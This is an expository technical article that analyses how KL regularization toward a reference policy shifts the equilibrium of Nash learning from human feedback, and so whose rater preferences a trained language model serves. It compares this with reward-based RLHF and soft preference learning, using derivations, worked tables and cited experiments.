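# How KL regularization to a reference policy changes whose preferences a preference-game equilibrium serves

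## The preference game, its equilibrium and the reference policy

In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), raters compare two of a language model's responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training pushes the model toward responses that win these comparisons. The older and more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first condenses the comparisons into one reward score per response and then trains the model to score highly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the score with a game in which two models each try to produce the response that raters prefer, and they train toward the equilibrium of that game.

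In practice, both procedures also include a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference policy. A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, with leanings it acquired from its own training text. The finished model therefore reflects both the raters' votes and the reference's leanings. When raters disagree, the balance between these two influences affects which raters the model serves.

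### From comparisons to a preference function

A rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one. Where raters rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats training on preferences as a voting problem. NLHF uses the pairs to estimate the preference function P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y′. Munos and colleagues train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the rater's choice. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best prediction equals the fraction of raters who would choose y.

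That fraction is an average over the whole pool. If group g makes up a share w_g of the raters, and P_g is the preference function of that group alone, then

P(y ≻ y′) = Σ_g w_g P_g(y ≻ y′).

Groups affect the game only through these weights. A group with 10% of the pool can move any comparison by at most ten percentage points, even if its members all agree. A group's weight is its share of the raters, which may be far from its share of the users or of the public. The comparisons also don't measure how strongly raters feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population in which everybody is indifferent from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views, since both produce a fifty-fifty result. They add that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair before training, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0 in the training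 data.

### The game and its equilibrium

The preference function extends from single responses to policies. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response drawn from π beats a response drawn from π′. In the preference game one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other chooses π′ and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst case:

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

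Any policy wins half the time against itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above one half. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, and that policy is the equilibrium.

Voting theorists had studied the same equilibrium for decades under the name maximal lottery. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the options whose expected majority margin against every other such distribution is at least zero, where the majority margin of y over y′ is P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y). Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that the equilibrium of the unregularized preference game is this lottery. Since the two probabilities sum to one, the margin equals 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, and doubling every payoff and subtracting one doesn't change the best strategy. The result still holds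 when some raters are indifferent, as long as they choose at random, because half of them then count for each side.

Because of this identity, established results about maximal lotteries also apply to the equilibrium. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports that a maximal lottery always exists and is almost always unique. It also reports that a maximal lottery puts all its probability on one option only when that option is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that a majority prefers to each of the others.

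### When one response beats every other

Suppose a Condorcet winner exists and the opponent always produces it. Any other response then wins less than half the time, and so does any mixture that includes one, so the only best reply is to always produce the winner too. This holds however small the majority is. With two possible responses and a pool that splits 51 to 49 in favor of the first, the equilibrium gives the first response every time.

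Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare this with reward-based RLHF in a population of five voters choosing among red, green and blue. Two voters rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

Reward-based RLHF gives a different answer. It usually fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their scores. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, which is the same ranking as the Borda count voting rule. In the example, red gets seven pairwise wins (five over green and two over blue), blue gets six and green gets two. A policy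 that maximizes only the reward therefore always answers red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a defect, because three of the five voters put blue first. The other two would disagree, since they rank blue last and the maximal lottery always picks it. They rank red first, and everyone else ranks it second. But red wins the Borda count only because the list includes green, which nobody ranks first, and not because the rule has any feature that protects minorities. If green is removed, blue has the higher Borda count and the minority loses under both methods.

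The same team ran the example on Google's pretrained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons by drawing two colors, then a voter, and recording that voter's choice. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model fitted to these data, and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, an algorithm in the NLHF family that rewards each sampled answer for how often it beats the other samples. The first copy ended up answering red and the second blue, each with probability close to 1. With green removed, both answered blue. These results closely match the theory, but the setting was about as favorable to the theory as it could be. The model had only three one-word answers to choose from, the self-play run used win rates taken directly from the dataset, and the KL coefficient was zero in both runs.

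### When majorities go in a circle

Sometimes no response beats all the others. Even when each rater is consistent, one majority can prefer y1 to y2, another y2 to y3, and a third y3 to y1. Every response then loses to another, so the equilibrium has to mix responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated such a cycle with three voters choosing among colors. The model trained by self-play chose each color about a third of the time, whereas the reward-trained model settled on green alone, although nothing in the votes favored it.

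Munos and colleagues use an example with cyclic preferences to argue that NLHF reflects the diversity of a population better than RLHF does. The example has three types of rater. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type chooses between the responses in the other two pairs with equal probability. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the pool, and each of the others makes up 1/3 + ε/2. At the NLHF equilibrium, y1 and y2 each have probability 1/3 + ε/2 and y3 has probability 1/3 − ε, so the mixture is almost even near ε = 0 and changes smoothly with the pool. The RLHF solution always chooses y1 when ε is just above zero and always chooses y2 when ε is just below zero.

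The same formula shows that the even mixture at ε = 0 is not proportional representation, although it looks like it. In an example derived from the formula, ε = 2/15 and the three types make up 20%, 40% and 40% of the pool. Then y2 beats y1 by 60 to 40, and the other two contests end 70 to 30.

| Type | Share of raters | Response it favors | Equilibrium probability of that response |
|---|---|---|---|
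| 1 | 20% | y2 | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | y1 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | y3 | 20% |

Type 1 is half the size of type 3 but sees its favorite twice as often as type 3 does. This happens because, in a three-way cycle, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two. When type 1 grows at the expense of the others, y2 beats y1 by more. The best protection against y2 is y3, so y3 becomes more common and type 1's favorite becomes rarer.

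The coin tosses do not cause the disproportion. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses y1, y2, y3, another 35% rank them y2, y3, y1, and the remaining 25% rank them y3, y1, y2. The game's equilibrium gives y1 a probability of 50%, y2 20% and y3 30%, so the group with 35% of the raters gets its first choice less often than the group with 25%. Random dictatorship, which Brandl and colleagues discuss, is proportional by construction because it draws one voter at random and returns that voter's favorite. Here it would give 40%, 35% and 25%. The preference game instead optimizes for not losing a head-to-head vote.

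*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if no pair of responses ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and a mixture otherwise. The paper then estimates how likely a winner is when a fixed number of labelers, at least three, each strictly rank all n responses. Each labeler's ranking is drawn independently from a Luce model, which fills the ranking from the top by picking among the remaining responses with probability proportional to fixed weights. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as n grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n with three labelers, and the rate approaches 1/n as the number of labelers grows. The result still holds if a small enough minority of the labelers have arbitrary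 rankings.

Liu and colleagues read this as evidence that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without any regularization. That conclusion depends a good deal on the model's assumptions and on the size of the panel. All labelers draw from the same distribution, so the basic model contains individuals who happen to differ but no lasting minority with its own views. Under a Luce model, a random labeler ranks y_i above y_j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where the λs are the weights. If one response has the largest weight, it therefore beats every other in a large enough pool of labelers, and the preference function of the whole population has a Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner disappears when a small panel ranks an enormous number of responses.

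Brandl and colleagues, however, call the equal-weights case of this model "highly unrealistic" and cite a review of 37 empirical studies, which found that majority cycles in elections are possible but probably not widespread. In simulations with 15 voters and more realistic preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. Language models choose among vastly more than fifty responses, so the election evidence does not establish how common cycles are for them either.

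A mixture of responses may contain nothing that a minority wants. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium stays inside the smallest set of responses that each beat everything outside the set. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give a harmless example in which the prompt asks for a summary of the French Revolution and the set might hold many good summaries with no overall winner. On a contested question, the same theorem can exclude a minority's view entirely. Suppose 60% of raters prefer any response that expresses view A to any response that expresses view B, and the other 40% prefer the reverse. Every A response then beats every B response by 60 to 40. Majority preferences among wordings of A may form a cycle, so the equilibrium may spread over dozens of them, but view B still gets probability zero.

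Even a response in the winning set can get zero probability at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues construct a cycle of four responses in which three each get probability one third and the fourth gets none, although the fourth beats one of the three by two votes to one.

### The reference policy and the penalty for leaving it

So far, the game involves only the raters. Developers add a reference policy, π_ref, which is a fixed model. Halpern and colleagues describe it as typically a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. In the text-summarization experiments of Munos and colleagues, it was the supervised model from which every other model started.

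KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Divergence computed with the natural logarithm is in nats. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference assigns 90% probability to the first and 10% to the second. A policy that copies the reference has a divergence of zero. One that splits evenly has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that never produces the rarer answer has a divergence of 0.11 nats, while one that never produces the common answer has a divergence of 2.30 nats, about 22 times as large. If the reference assigns an answer zero probability, any policy that sometimes produces it has infinite divergence.

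In the regularized game, each player's payoff falls by the regularization strength τ times the divergence of that player's own policy from the reference, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, which balances win rates against the probabilities that the reference assigns.

They give two reasons for the penalty. First, an ideal preference function would not depend on which policy wrote the responses in the training data, but a model fitted to finite data is more accurate where the data are dense. If the reference generated the responses that raters compared, the model's estimates are most trustworthy near the reference. Second, developers may already know that the reference is safe and may need the trained model to stay near it.

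Neither reason concerns whose views the reference represents, so a reference could meet both conditions and still express one group's outlook far more often than another's. The statistical reason may also work against a minority. If the reference rarely produces the responses that the minority favors, raters rarely compare them, and the preference model is least reliable for those responses. That unreliability is then a reason to stay close to the reference, which keeps those responses rare.

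Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise a related worry about reward-based RLHF. The KL penalty leaves the trained model somewhere between what the raters chose and the pretrained model, which is not guaranteed to be aligned. They suggest thinking of the pretrained model as a rough random dictatorship whose voters are the people who wrote the training text, each weighted by how much they wrote. This is only an analogy, since writing a web page is not the same as casting a vote. If it is even roughly right, the penalty makes the trained model reflect the preferences of those writers as well as the raters.

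## How the regularized equilibrium weighs the reference against the raters

The equilibrium of the regularized game has a simple form, so we can calculate how much weight it gives the raters and the reference. These weights depend on τ, the size of the majority, and how lopsided the reference already is.

### The regularized game and its fixed point

Munos and colleagues define the regularized preference between two policies as

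P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

One player chooses π to maximize this number, and the other chooses π′ to minimize it. Each player's penalty also raises the opponent's payoff by the same amount, so the two payoffs still sum to one, and any policy still scores one half against itself.

The penalty can change the number of equilibria, however. If raters split evenly between two responses, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the unregularized game. The penalty leaves only one equilibrium, because the KL divergence is strictly convex in a player's policy and the win rate is linear. Both players choose the same policy at that equilibrium. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that the equilibrium of the same game solves the game for each prompt separately, so we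 can analyze one prompt at a time.

To find the equilibrium π*, suppose the opponent already plays it. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, and the player chooses π to maximize

Σ_y π(y) P(y ≻ π*) − τ Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here P(y ≻ π*) is the probability that a random rater prefers y to a response drawn from π*. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the payoff. The marginal payoff P(y ≻ π*) − τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ must therefore be the same for every response. Since π* is the best reply to itself, solving for π(y) gives

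π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The factor π_ref(y) is the weight a response has before raters' preferences are applied. If it is zero, the response has zero probability at equilibrium, however much raters like it. The exponential factor adjusts this weight according to raters' preferences. Because P(y ≻ π*) lies between 0 and 1, the exponential factor lies between 1 and e^(1/τ), so preferences can multiply a response's weight enormously when τ is small but have little effect when τ is large. The equilibrium is a fixed point, appearing on both sides of the equation because how well a response does depends on what the opponent produces.

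Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state the same condition in terms of logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities of the responses. The equilibrium logits equal the reference logits plus the win rates divided by τ. They identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but do not always choose the best one. They also list four algorithms that aim at this equilibrium, including Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed.

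A trained model may still be some distance from the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps of an exact version of Nash-MD, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Their summarization experiments ran for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008, which gives a bound of about 12.5 nats, a very weak guarantee. The experiments also used an approximate version of the algorithm, which the theorem does not cover. Since training starts at the reference, stopping early probably leaves a model closer to the reference than the formula predicts.

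### Two responses

The balance is easiest to see with two responses, A and B, where a share p of raters prefers A. Two copies of the same response tie, so the win rates against the equilibrium are

P(A ≻ π*) = ½ π*(A) + p π*(B),

P(B ≻ π*) = (1 − p) π*(A) + ½ π*(B).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (p − ½)(π*(A) + π*(B)), which is just p − ½. The opponent's mixture drops out. Dividing the fixed-point formula for A by the one for B also removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves

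ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (p − ½)/τ.

The log odds of A over B at equilibrium are the reference's log odds plus a term from the raters.

Ye and colleagues use self-play IPO (identity preference optimization), one of the training methods in this family, and it shows where the raters' term comes from. The model samples two responses, and a preference model picks the winner. Training then moves the log odds of the winner over the loser, measured relative to the reference, toward a fixed target of 1/(2τ). If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the target for A's log odds is +1/(2τ) in that share and −1/(2τ) in the rest, so the average target is (2p − 1)/(2τ) = (p − ½)/τ.

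The table shows the formula's equilibrium probability of B when 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B.

| Reference share of B | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000003% | 0.55% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 0.00003% | 4.7% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.0003% | 31% | 83% |

Every entry is below B's reference share, because a majority for A lowers B's probability at any τ. A stronger penalty only makes the reduction smaller. If the reference gives B 10%, the model answers B less than 10% of the time at any τ, even though 20% of raters prefer B. If the reference gives B 90% and τ is 0.5, the model answers B five times out of six, although 80% of raters prefer A.

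The formula does not pull the result toward B's 20% share of the population. If the reference policy gives B 50%, B ends up with 20% when τ is about 0.22. If the reference gives B 90%, τ must be about 0.084, and if it gives B 10%, no value of τ works. To get proportional results from τ alone, a developer would need a different setting for each prompt, and would have to know both B's reference share and the split among raters to find it.

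Real prompts have many possible responses, but the formula still applies to two competing views, A and B, if a share p of raters prefers every A response to every B response, the rest prefer the reverse, and all raters are indifferent among responses that express the same view. Responses that express the same view then have the same win rate against π*, so adding up the probabilities within each view gives the two-response formula again, with π_ref(B) as the total probability the reference gives to view B. The outcome can differ when raters also have preferences among responses within a view.

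### The reference as a bloc of votes

The formula implies that the model produces A more often than B exactly when

p − ½ > τ ln[π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)].

Suppose the reference favors B by 9 to 1 and τ is 0.1. The right-hand side is then about 0.22, so A needs more than 72% of the raters. At that threshold, A leads by 72 raters to 28, so the reference has the same effect on which one comes out ahead as 44 extra votes for B per hundred raters. If the raters split 70 to 30 for A, B still comes out ahead, because the extra votes raise its total to 74.

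The next table gives the share of raters that must prefer A before the model produces it more often than B.

| Reference odds in favor of B | τ = 0.008 | τ = 0.02 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 50.9% | 52.2% | 61.0% | Impossible |
| 9 to 1 | 51.8% | 54.4% | 72.0% | Impossible |
| 99 to 1 | 53.7% | 59.2% | 96.0% | Impossible |
| 999 to 1 | 55.5% | 63.8% | Impossible | Impossible |

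Munos and colleagues selected τ = 0.008 for their game-trained summarizers after trying four values between 0.005 and 0.02. At 0.008, the equilibrium is close to plain majority rule, and the reference changes the winner only when the vote is close or the reference almost never produces the majority's choice. But their task was summarization, where the trade-off between raters and reference matters less than it does on a contested question. A developer more worried about leaving the reference might choose a larger τ, which would let the reference override much larger majorities.

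When raters split evenly (p = ½), the raters' term is zero and the equilibrium equals the reference at every τ. This holds whether the split comes from indifference or from strong disagreement. If the reference gives view A 95% probability and the population is polarized, the half that prefers the other view sees it 5% of the time, even though it has as many votes as the half that prefers A.

Regularization also keeps close votes from being all-or-nothing. Without it, a 51–49 majority gets its preferred response every time. With an even reference, the same majority gets that response 52.5% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 62% of the time at τ = 0.02.

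The formula also separates the influence of each group of raters. If group g has a share w_g of the pool and a fraction p_g of its members prefers A, then p − ½ is the sum of w_g(p_g − ½) over all groups. One group can therefore add at most w_g/(2τ) to the log odds. At τ = 0.1, a group with 10% of the raters can add at most 0.5, which multiplies the odds by 1.65. Reference odds of 9 to 1 contribute 2.2, more than four times as much. The reference odds can therefore affect the result far more than a small group's votes.

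Ye and colleagues describe the KL coefficient as reflecting "the degree of our belief in the oracle", the source of the preference judgments. Their reasons for doubting the oracle include unrepresentative labelers and labelers' mistakes. On this view, the penalty protects against a bad sample of raters, but it does not protect a group that is underrepresented in both the rater pool and the reference policy's training text.

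### The ceiling on the raters' influence

The "impossible" entries in the table arise because the raters' term cannot exceed 1/(2τ), the value it reaches when everyone prefers A and p − ½ is one half. In self-play IPO, this is because each vote for A has a target of 1/(2τ), and averaging identical targets cannot give a larger number.

The reference's term has no such maximum, because its log odds grow without limit as the probability of one response approaches zero. At τ = 0.1 the raters can contribute at most 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 148. If the reference favors B over A by more than 148 to 1, the model keeps producing B more often than A even when every rater prefers A. The same happens to any view with a reference share below about 0.67%.

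The ceiling also leaves some probability on responses that nobody wants. With an even reference and τ = 0.1, a response that loses every comparison still appears 0.67% of the time, or about once in 150 answers. This floor helps a minority if the response expresses its view, but it also means the policy keeps producing the response if it is an insult or a dangerous instruction.

How often developers reach the ceiling depends on how extreme the reference odds are, and for individual wordings they can be very extreme. Ye and colleagues cite earlier RLHF training in which the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the initial model averaged more than e^25. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the 7-billion-parameter and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model. By comparison, the raters' term in the two-response formula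 cannot exceed 62.5 even at τ = 0.008.

These figures are for exact strings of text, so they overstate the problem for views, which can be worded in many ways. A view's reference share is the total probability of all its wordings, so it could be 30% even if no single sentence expressing the view has a probability above one in a billion. The ceiling is more likely to matter for a view that the reference hardly ever expresses in any wording, such as a position common in one country but nearly absent from the training text.

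### The same τ in reward-based RLHF

Reward-based RLHF also multiplies the reference by a factor that depends on the votes, but the factor is different. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that with two responses its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · p_y^(1/τ), where p_y is the share of raters who prefer y. Taking the ratio for A and B gives

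ln[π(A)/π(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + ln[p/(1 − p)]/τ.

The reference's term is the same as in the preference game. The raters' term now contains the log odds of the vote. These go to infinity as the raters approach unanimity, so a large enough majority can outweigh any finite reference odds.

At τ = 0.1, the exponent 1/τ is ten. Repeatedly drawing a response from the reference, asking ten random raters to compare it with the alternative, and keeping it only if all ten prefer it gives exactly the RLHF distribution. A response that 20% of raters prefer passes this test about once in ten million tries, while one that 80% prefer passes about one time in nine. At τ = 0.01, all of a hundred raters would have to prefer the response.

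The table compares the probability of B under the two methods at τ = 0.1 with an even reference.

| Raters who prefer A | B in the preference game | B in reward-based RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| 60% | 26.9% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 4.7% | 0.0001% |
| 99% | 0.74% | Practically zero |
| 100% | 0.67% | Zero |

The 80% row of the RLHF column matches an example from Slocum and colleagues in which the majority response has a probability of 99.9999%. At any given τ, the raters' term in RLHF is at least four times as large as in the preference game. The ratio is close to 4 for narrow majorities and rises to 4.6 at 80% and 9.4 at 99%. Reference odds of 9 to 1 outweigh any majority below 72% in the game, but only majorities below 55.5% in RLHF.

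NLHF and RLHF treat minorities differently here because they count votes in different units. NLHF uses the probability that one response is preferred to another, and RLHF uses the log odds. Ye and colleagues note that the game could also use the log odds as its payoff. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the game then splits into two separate reward-maximization problems, and each player does ordinary regularized RLHF. With only two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits any vote short of unanimity, so the change of payoff turns one formula into the other. Ye and colleagues say they kept the probability "mostly for historical reasons", so a designer could keep the game and remove the ceiling by using the log odds instead.

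Developers also use different values of τ for the two methods. Slocum and colleagues report that typical values for RLHF and its close relative direct preference optimization lie between 0.01 and 0.1. Munos and colleagues tuned the two methods separately and selected 0.05 for RLHF, about six times the 0.008 they chose for the game. In the two-response formulas, an 80% majority then contributes 27.7 to the log odds in RLHF and 37.5 in the game. At these settings, the game pushes harder toward the majority than RLHF does whenever that majority is below about 94%. The comparison is rough, because a trained reward model's scores need not match the log odds of the votes. It does show that readers cannot tell which of two models stays closer to its reference by comparing their values of τ.

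Changing the units can change which policy comes out best, as well as how strongly training pushes toward it. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with scores of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. Without restrictions, both methods choose the second response. Suppose instead that the first response must be exactly twice as likely as the second, a restriction that a strong KL penalty on the choice between those two could approximate. The highest average reward then comes from a mixture of two thirds the first response and one third the second, which scores 0.73 against 0.69 for the third response. But raters prefer the third response to that mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons, so the preference game selects the third response. The methods differ because the second response's lopsided wins add extra weight to the average reward, whereas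 the game's result depends only on how often a policy wins.

### When the penalty blocks a policy that raters prefer

Without regularization, no policy can beat the equilibrium in a vote. With regularization some policies can, and the definition of the game limits by how much. An equilibrium policy never scores less than one half in the regularized game, so P_τ(π ≻ π*) ≤ ½ for every policy π. Writing out P_τ and moving the penalties to the right-hand side gives

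P(π ≻ π*) − ½ ≤ τ [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)].

The left-hand side is π's lead over the equilibrium among raters. The right-hand side is the extra penalty for using π. A policy that beats the equilibrium among raters can still fail to replace it if the policy is far enough from the reference.

With τ = 0.1, a reference that gives B 90%, and raters who prefer A by 70 to 30, the equilibrium produces A 45% of the time and B 55%. A policy that always answers A would beat it in 61% of comparisons, 11 percentage points above an even split. But that policy is 2.30 nats from the reference, compared with 0.41 for the equilibrium. Multiplied by τ, the extra distance adds a penalty of 0.19, which exceeds the 0.11 gain, so the policy that most raters prefer scores lower than the equilibrium.

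The exact size of the lead follows from the fixed point. Taking logarithms of the formula for π*, averaging once over π and once over π*, and subtracting gives

P(π ≻ π*) − ½ = τ [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π*)].

Ye and colleagues state a version of this identity for any KL-penalized optimization. In the example, the last term is 0.08, the difference between the extra penalty of 0.19 and the lead of 0.11.

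Substituting the reference for π gives a guarantee in the other direction. The equilibrium's lead over the reference equals τ times the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions, so it is never negative. Since a lead cannot exceed one half, the equilibrium is never more than 1/(2τ) nats from the reference. Regularized training to equilibrium therefore cannot produce a model that raters, taken together, like less than the reference. Individual groups of raters have no such guarantee, because the lead is an average over the whole pool and a minority can be worse off even when the average rises.

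An experiment by Ye and colleagues fits this picture, although it did not train to the equilibrium. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with offline IPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, at three strengths of regularization. The trained model beat its reference in 71.0% of comparisons at a coefficient of 1.0, 79.5% at 0.5 and 87.9% at 0.1. The judge was the preference model that had labeled the training data, so the results show how closely training followed that judge and give no information about groups of people. The coefficients also don't correspond to τ in the formulas, because Ye and colleagues divided each response's log-probability by its length. They did this because the undivided version usually failed to converge. For two responses of 200 tokens, it has the same effect as dividing τ by 200.

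The blocking inequality applies equally to majorities and minorities. In the 70–30 example, the blocked policy is the majority's, and the 30% who prefer B benefit because the reference already favored their response. If the reference had given B only 10%, the equilibrium would produce B 1.5% of the time. The penalty would still keep B above zero, but raising it above the reference's 10% would both lose votes and increase the penalty.

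## Two effects inside the KL penalty: spreading probability and favoring the reference

The KL penalty combines two effects that can help different groups of raters. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms separates them:

−τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ H(π) + τ Σ_y π(y) ln π_ref(y).

The policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) ln π(y), is zero if the policy always gives the same response and highest if all responses are equally likely. The last sum is the average log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's responses. It is never above zero, and it is highest when the policy always gives the reference's most likely response. Subtracting the penalty is therefore the same as adding an entropy bonus, which ignores the reference, and an anchor bonus, which favors the responses the reference favors.

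The table shows both quantities, in nats, for a reference that gives A 90% and B 10%.

| Policy | Entropy | Average log-probability under the reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Copies the reference | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.69 | −1.20 | 0.51 |
| Always B | 0 | −2.30 | 2.30 |

Maximizing the entropy bonus alone would give an even split. With only the anchor bonus, the policy would choose A every time, which is more extreme than the reference. The sum of the two bonuses is highest at the reference.

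The entropy bonus shifts probability toward whichever response is losing, no matter who prefers it, while the anchor bonus favors people who prefer what the reference already tends to produce. Since the ordinary penalty gives both the same weight τ, a developer who raises τ to get more varied answers also strengthens the pull toward the reference.

### Separate weights in reward-based training

Slocum and colleagues separate the two weights in reward-based RLHF. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes the average reward plus α times the entropy plus γ times the average log-probability under the reference. With two responses, the optimal policy is

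π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(γ/α) · p_y^(1/α),

where p_y is again the share of raters who prefer y. Setting α = γ = τ gives back ordinary RLHF and its near-total collapse onto the majority's response, which Slocum and colleagues attribute to the KL term. But removing the term would make the collapse complete, because a policy that maximizes reward alone always gives the top-scoring response. The problem is that typical values of τ are small, and raising τ also gives the reference more influence.

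At α = 1, the vote shares are no longer raised to a high power. Slocum and colleagues describe this setting as proportional representation, though their formal statement says the result is "weighted by a reference policy prior". The strength of that weighting depends on γ. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B and the reference favors A by 9 to 1. The formula then gives B 2.7% at γ = 1 and 16.7% at γ = 0.1. B gets 20%, matching its share of the vote, only at γ = 0.

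The ratio α/γ works like a sampling temperature. Soft Preference Learning takes the ordinary RLHF policy with τ = γ, raises each response's probability to the power γ/α, and rescales the results to sum to one. Ordinary temperature does this separately at each token, so unlikely tokens can accumulate until the text becomes incoherent. Flattening the distribution over whole responses avoids this and keeps their ranking by probability. With a uniform reference policy and γ = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 1 raises the probability of the response preferred by a 20% minority from about one in a million to one in five, but no value of α can make it the most common answer.

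### Experiments with separate weights

Slocum and colleagues tested the method with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 5,000 steps on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, with γ = 0.1 and α/γ between 1 and 11. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They measured diversity by the distance between numerical representations of the responses' meaning, and by GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how much the responses disagreed logically and varied in content. They measured quality by win rates on the Arena-Hard benchmark, scores from a separate reward model, and likelihood under the reference policy.

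Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature for all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. In six of those pairings, it also outperformed three sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens.

The largest α tested was 1.1, slightly above the value that theory associates with proportional shares. Responses at that setting were still mostly readable but lower in quality, and Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best. They suggest noise in the data as one explanation. Raters of HH-RLHF disagree 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement may be random error, which a model that matched the votes would reproduce.

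Another test bears more directly on whose views a model expresses. Slocum and colleagues had each model write 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini scored every response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On the median question, Soft Preference Learning at α/γ = 2 produced a wider spread of positions than standard DPO. DPO at temperature 1.4 had a similar spread, but its text was less coherent. GPT-4o-mini scored one of its answers as strong agreement even though the answer had broken down into stray words and bits of code, so some of DPO's spread at that temperature may not reflect opinions. The test shows that α changes the range of positions a model takes, but it does not show whether any group gets its proportional share, because it did not compare the models with any human population.

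The extra variety helped on hard mathematics problems but reduced accuracy on easy ones. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model and sampled 128 solutions to each problem. On the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, at least one solution was correct 58.3% of the time at α/γ = 1.1, compared with 48.8% for standard DPO. On the easy problems, a single attempt succeeded 24.3% of the time, compared with 34.2% for DPO. The entropy bonus raises the probability of losing responses even when they lose because they are wrong. The advantage on hard problems also depended on the sampling method. When both methods used min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the harder MATH dataset.

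### Separate weights in the preference game

These results are all for reward-based training, but we can derive the equivalent formula for the preference game. Give each player α times the entropy of its own policy plus γ times the average log-probability under the reference, and subtract the same quantities for the opponent. At equilibrium, the marginal payoff P(y ≻ π*) + γ ln π_ref(y) − α ln π*(y) − α must be the same for every response. Therefore

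π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(γ/α) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/α) / Z.

With two responses, and a share p of raters who prefer A, the opponent's mixture cancels as before, leaving

ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = (γ/α) ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (p − ½)/α.

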